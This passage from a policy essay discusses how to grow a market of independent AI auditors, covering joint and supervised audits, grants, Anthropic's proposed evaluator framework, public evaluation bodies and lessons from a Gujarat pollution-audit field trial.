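Clients would hire provisional auditors only if developers could use the reports to meet their legal duties and the auditors' status did not expire because the authority was slow to inspect them. A two-year limit on the EU's medical-device certifiers would have closed firms that had done nothing wrong.

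A government could also use these supervised audits to test the standard itself. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a June 2026 version of SB 813 would have allowed voluntary pilot programmes to assess how well the state's standards worked. If supervisors kept having to explain the same rule to competent newcomers, the rule would probably need rewriting.

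### Joint audits

In a joint audit, two firms share the work and both sign the report. French law requires this of companies that publish consolidated accounts, which is partly why smaller firms still audit some large French companies. Denmark had a similar rule but dropped it in 2005. In AI, METR and Redwood Research worked together on the Hugging Face investigation, though both are small.

In a joint audit, unlike a subcontract, Larkfield would have its own contract with the developer, could publish its disagreement with the large firm, and would gain a record of comparable work. The developer pays both firms and would have to win over both to hide a problem. But if the large firm picks its partner, Larkfield may hesitate to contradict it, so the authority should pair the firms or let the developer choose each one separately.

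The firms should divide the work by skill and overlap only on the most dangerous parts. Suppose a large accounting firm would find half the serious faults in a developer's controls, and Larkfield would find 70 per cent. If both examined everything independently, they would find 85 per cent, but with twice the labour of splitting the work. If each took a random half, they would find only 60 per cent, which is less than Larkfield would find alone.

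Liability is another obstacle. If each firm were liable for the whole report, Larkfield would need insurance against the accounting firm's mistakes. A rule could limit each firm's liability to the parts it examined, as long as one firm remained responsible for how the parts fit together.

### Start-up grants

A grant could support a new firm until it earns its first fee. In the earlier example, six founders waiting a year for approval lost $1.2 million in salaries, and accreditation cost another $200,000. Giving five such firms $1.4 million each would cost $7 million. If twelve large developers split that equally, each would pay about $583,000, or 0.12 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year.

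The British government's 2025 roadmap, published by DSIT, included £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund. Developers also give grants. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* describes Anthropic's offer to pay outsiders to develop evaluations, and notes that Anthropic had not made clear how it would share the results with the rest of the industry.

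A grant from a developer makes an auditor dependent on a company it may have to audit. METR avoids this problem by refusing companies' money, but only an organisation with generous donors can do that. Government grants also avoid it, though they add no capacity if the new firms hire their staff from existing auditors. Governments could therefore pay firms more for each person they recruit from another field, such as conventional software security, and train.

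### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, combines several of these ideas. Within six months of the law's enactment, it would require some developers to regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. This would apply to developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

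Anthropic acknowledges that there is not yet a mature body of evaluators. It asks governments to publish standards for evaluators, explore a licensing system, and provide resources for new organisations that want to do the work. Governments or a common industry fund would pay evaluators, so that none depended on a particular developer. Evaluators would also have to certify their independence and might have to disclose their funding, shareholdings and board seats.

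The framework also addresses "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for the most lenient evaluator. To prevent this, a government agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. The agency could also intervene if an evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access. It could judge qualifications through licensing, published standards, ratings or case-by-case review.

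Anthropic's proposed framework would suit a firm like Larkfield because it sets no minimum headcount and scales the security an evaluator needs to the access it gets. But it doesn't say how much developers would pay into a common fund or who would run the fund. A new evaluator would also have no published reviews to rate, so it might never join the group that gets assignments. Reserving a few lower-stakes assignments for supervised newcomers would fix this second problem.

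The six-month deadline looks too short. If the law requires licences, officials would have to write the rules and assess applicants before developers could hire an auditor. Starting with case-by-case review would be more realistic.

In 2024, according to the California committee, Anthropic wanted government, industry and academics to develop outside testing by building prototypes. By June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory tests by a "qualified third party". OpenAI also backs compulsory audits. A common fund would also help small firms keep the distance from developers' other business that evaluators called for in their open letter.

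### The pollution audits in Gujarat

A large field trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested random assignment of auditors and payment from a common fund. Since 1996, a court order had required the state's most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant had chosen and paid its own auditor.

The rules already required every audit team to have at least four members, with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and at least two of them needed a year's experience. Teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

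These rules did not keep auditors honest. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants could choose a lenient auditor, and auditors known for leniency attracted business.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed these incentives in an experiment with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years. The other plants went on hiring auditors as before. The new rules had four parts:

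- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, giving audit firms plants in proportion to their number of certified teams.
- A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

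The researchers also sent the colleges to repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, which showed how far auditors had been misreporting. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 93 per cent of those plants as within the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73 per cent falling between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings.

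Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported compliance in about 29 per cent of readings. Under the new rules this fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some false reporting remained. For soot and dust, 39 per cent of auditors' readings under the new rules were still just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeat readings.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules, and the same firms reported more pollution under the new ones. This suggests that the increase wasn't due to better auditors joining the new scheme, and that these firms already knew how to report high readings.

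The plants then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, so plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. Honest audits of AI developers may similarly change little if the authority rarely acts on them.

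Duflo and colleagues can't tell which part of the package had the largest effect, because they introduced the first three together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeated readings, for example, a plant could bribe an assigned auditor. The trial lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun colluding with auditors in a longer one.

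They put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

### What Gujarat can teach about AI auditors

The experiment shows that incentives can make qualified auditors much more honest, but it provides almost no evidence about how to make auditors competent. Both groups of plants had the same staffing rules, so the experiment can't show whether those rules helped. The auditors were also taking standard measurements that they already knew how to take. A bonus for accuracy wouldn't help an AI evaluator find a flaw that nobody knows how to detect.

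AI results are also harder to check. If a model completes a hacking task in 10 of 100 attempts, a second run could easily give 6 or 14 by chance. An authority that cut Larkfield's pay for such a difference would be punishing bad luck, so it should penalise only differences too large or too consistent to be due to chance.

Suppose twelve developers each paid $1.1 million a year into a pool run by the authority. Twelve audits at $1 million each would use $12 million of the $13.2 million. Repeating a sample of each audit's tests, at 20 person-days per audit, would take 240 person-days and cost about $800,000 at Larkfield's rates. The remaining $400,000 would cover the accreditation costs of two new firms.

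The pool would also solve a problem with income caps. Larkfield could keep four clients, because none of them could cut off a quarter of its income for a bad report. The authority could still cut off its income, so an auditor that loses its assignments should have a right of appeal.

Random assignment works less well when there are few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more wanted to join the trial than it needed. In AI, excluding auditors who have conflicts of interest or are accredited only for other tasks might leave just one or two for a developer, which could then guess who would be assigned. Assignments should also last several years, because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial audits.

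### Public evaluation bodies

A public body could take over the tasks that need the most people or the most sensitive access. Stein and colleagues make the fullest case for this, based on their comparison of audit systems in other industries. In aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, officials help write the rules, gather evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors.

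They attribute the difference mainly to four conditions: how much harm a failure could do to others, how uncertain the risk is, how sensitive the information is, and how much it costs to check a company's claims. Where these are high, they recommend public bodies or auditors appointed by them. Where these are low, efficiency matters more, and the work can go to whoever has the staff, skills and access. They therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests of critical risks that need access to a model's internals. A private market under public oversight would handle governance audits, most security audits and simpler tests that only query a model.

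The evidence for this is limited because the study compares who does the audits but does not measure whether they work. Aviation is one of its main examples of public involvement, yet Boeing's own employees approved parts of the 737 MAX.

The proposal could also take away the work Larkfield does best, since the critical tests include advanced hacking. Larkfield would do better if the public body appointed it to run them. Stein and colleagues note that auditors appointed by the public body have a reason to do good work, because officials decide whether to rehire them, while those chosen by developers have a reason to be lenient. They also suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited outside experts to call on when demand rises.

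A public body in a country like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff, according to an estimate that scales staff numbers by industry revenue, the same method used for the earlier accounting and nuclear figures. Aviation has about 1,800 audit staff for $63 billion of revenue, or 29 per billion, which gives 600 to 900 people for AI after rounding. The same calculation gives 250 to 400 people based on power-grid cybersecurity and 100 to 200 based on medical devices.

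Under this method, the estimate would double if AI revenue doubled, even if the number of models stayed the same. The low figure based on accounting is also misleading, because it counts only two SEC officials who oversee the PCAOB and leaves out the hundreds of PCAOB staff who do the inspecting. A government that leaves audits to private firms may still need a large inspectorate.

A calculation based on workload gives a similar answer. Experts estimated that one full model evaluation takes 935 to 8,580 person-days, so the body would need between about 60 and 540 people to do one a year for each of twelve developers.

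If a new American body quickly recruited a few hundred specialists, it could hurt small auditors, because many of the recruits would come from the firms it was meant to support. METR and Apollo have 52 technical staff between them, and the UK AI Security Institute already has about twice as many.

A smaller public body could serve as a backstop, as NTIA proposed. It would audit a developer only when no private auditor was free. With two private auditors and twelve developers, one or two developers would have nobody to hire, by the earlier estimate. Two audits of 300 person-days would need four people, plus a reviewer.

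Stein and colleagues propose funding public bodies and outside auditors from a mix of public budgets and industry fees. A public body doesn't depend on any one developer's business, but a minister can cut its budget or may want a national company to do well. Favouritism would be easier to spot if the body published the reasons for its decisions and treated similar models alike.

Anthropic's framework would let a government evaluator supplement private ones or eventually replace them. Elsewhere, Anthropic has supported both independent evaluation and government testing and argued for well-funded teams inside NIST. If a government expects to replace private evaluators, it should say so early, because few people will start a firm that the government plans to replace.

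### Matching the help to the problem

Authorities should identify the problem before paying to solve it. For example, a common fund would not have made Irregular check its internet connection, and a secure room would not have stopped auditors in Gujarat from inventing readings.

| Problem | Design that addresses it | Signs that the scheme needs revising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incompetence | Accreditation for each task, supervised first audits, tests with planted faults | Repeat audits find serious faults that accredited firms missed; almost everyone passes, or almost nobody does |
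| Dishonesty | Random assignment, pay from a common fund, repeated tests | Results cluster just inside a limit; one firm's findings are always milder than the repeats; developers can predict their auditor |
| Insecurity | A security check before the first audit, shared facilities, a check of the connection before every test | Outsiders discover incidents before the auditor reports them; firms with good paperwork fail surprise checks |
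| Scarcity | Start-up grants, provisional accreditation, joint audits, a public backstop | Waiting times grow; new firms staff themselves from old ones; the backstop audits the same developers every year |
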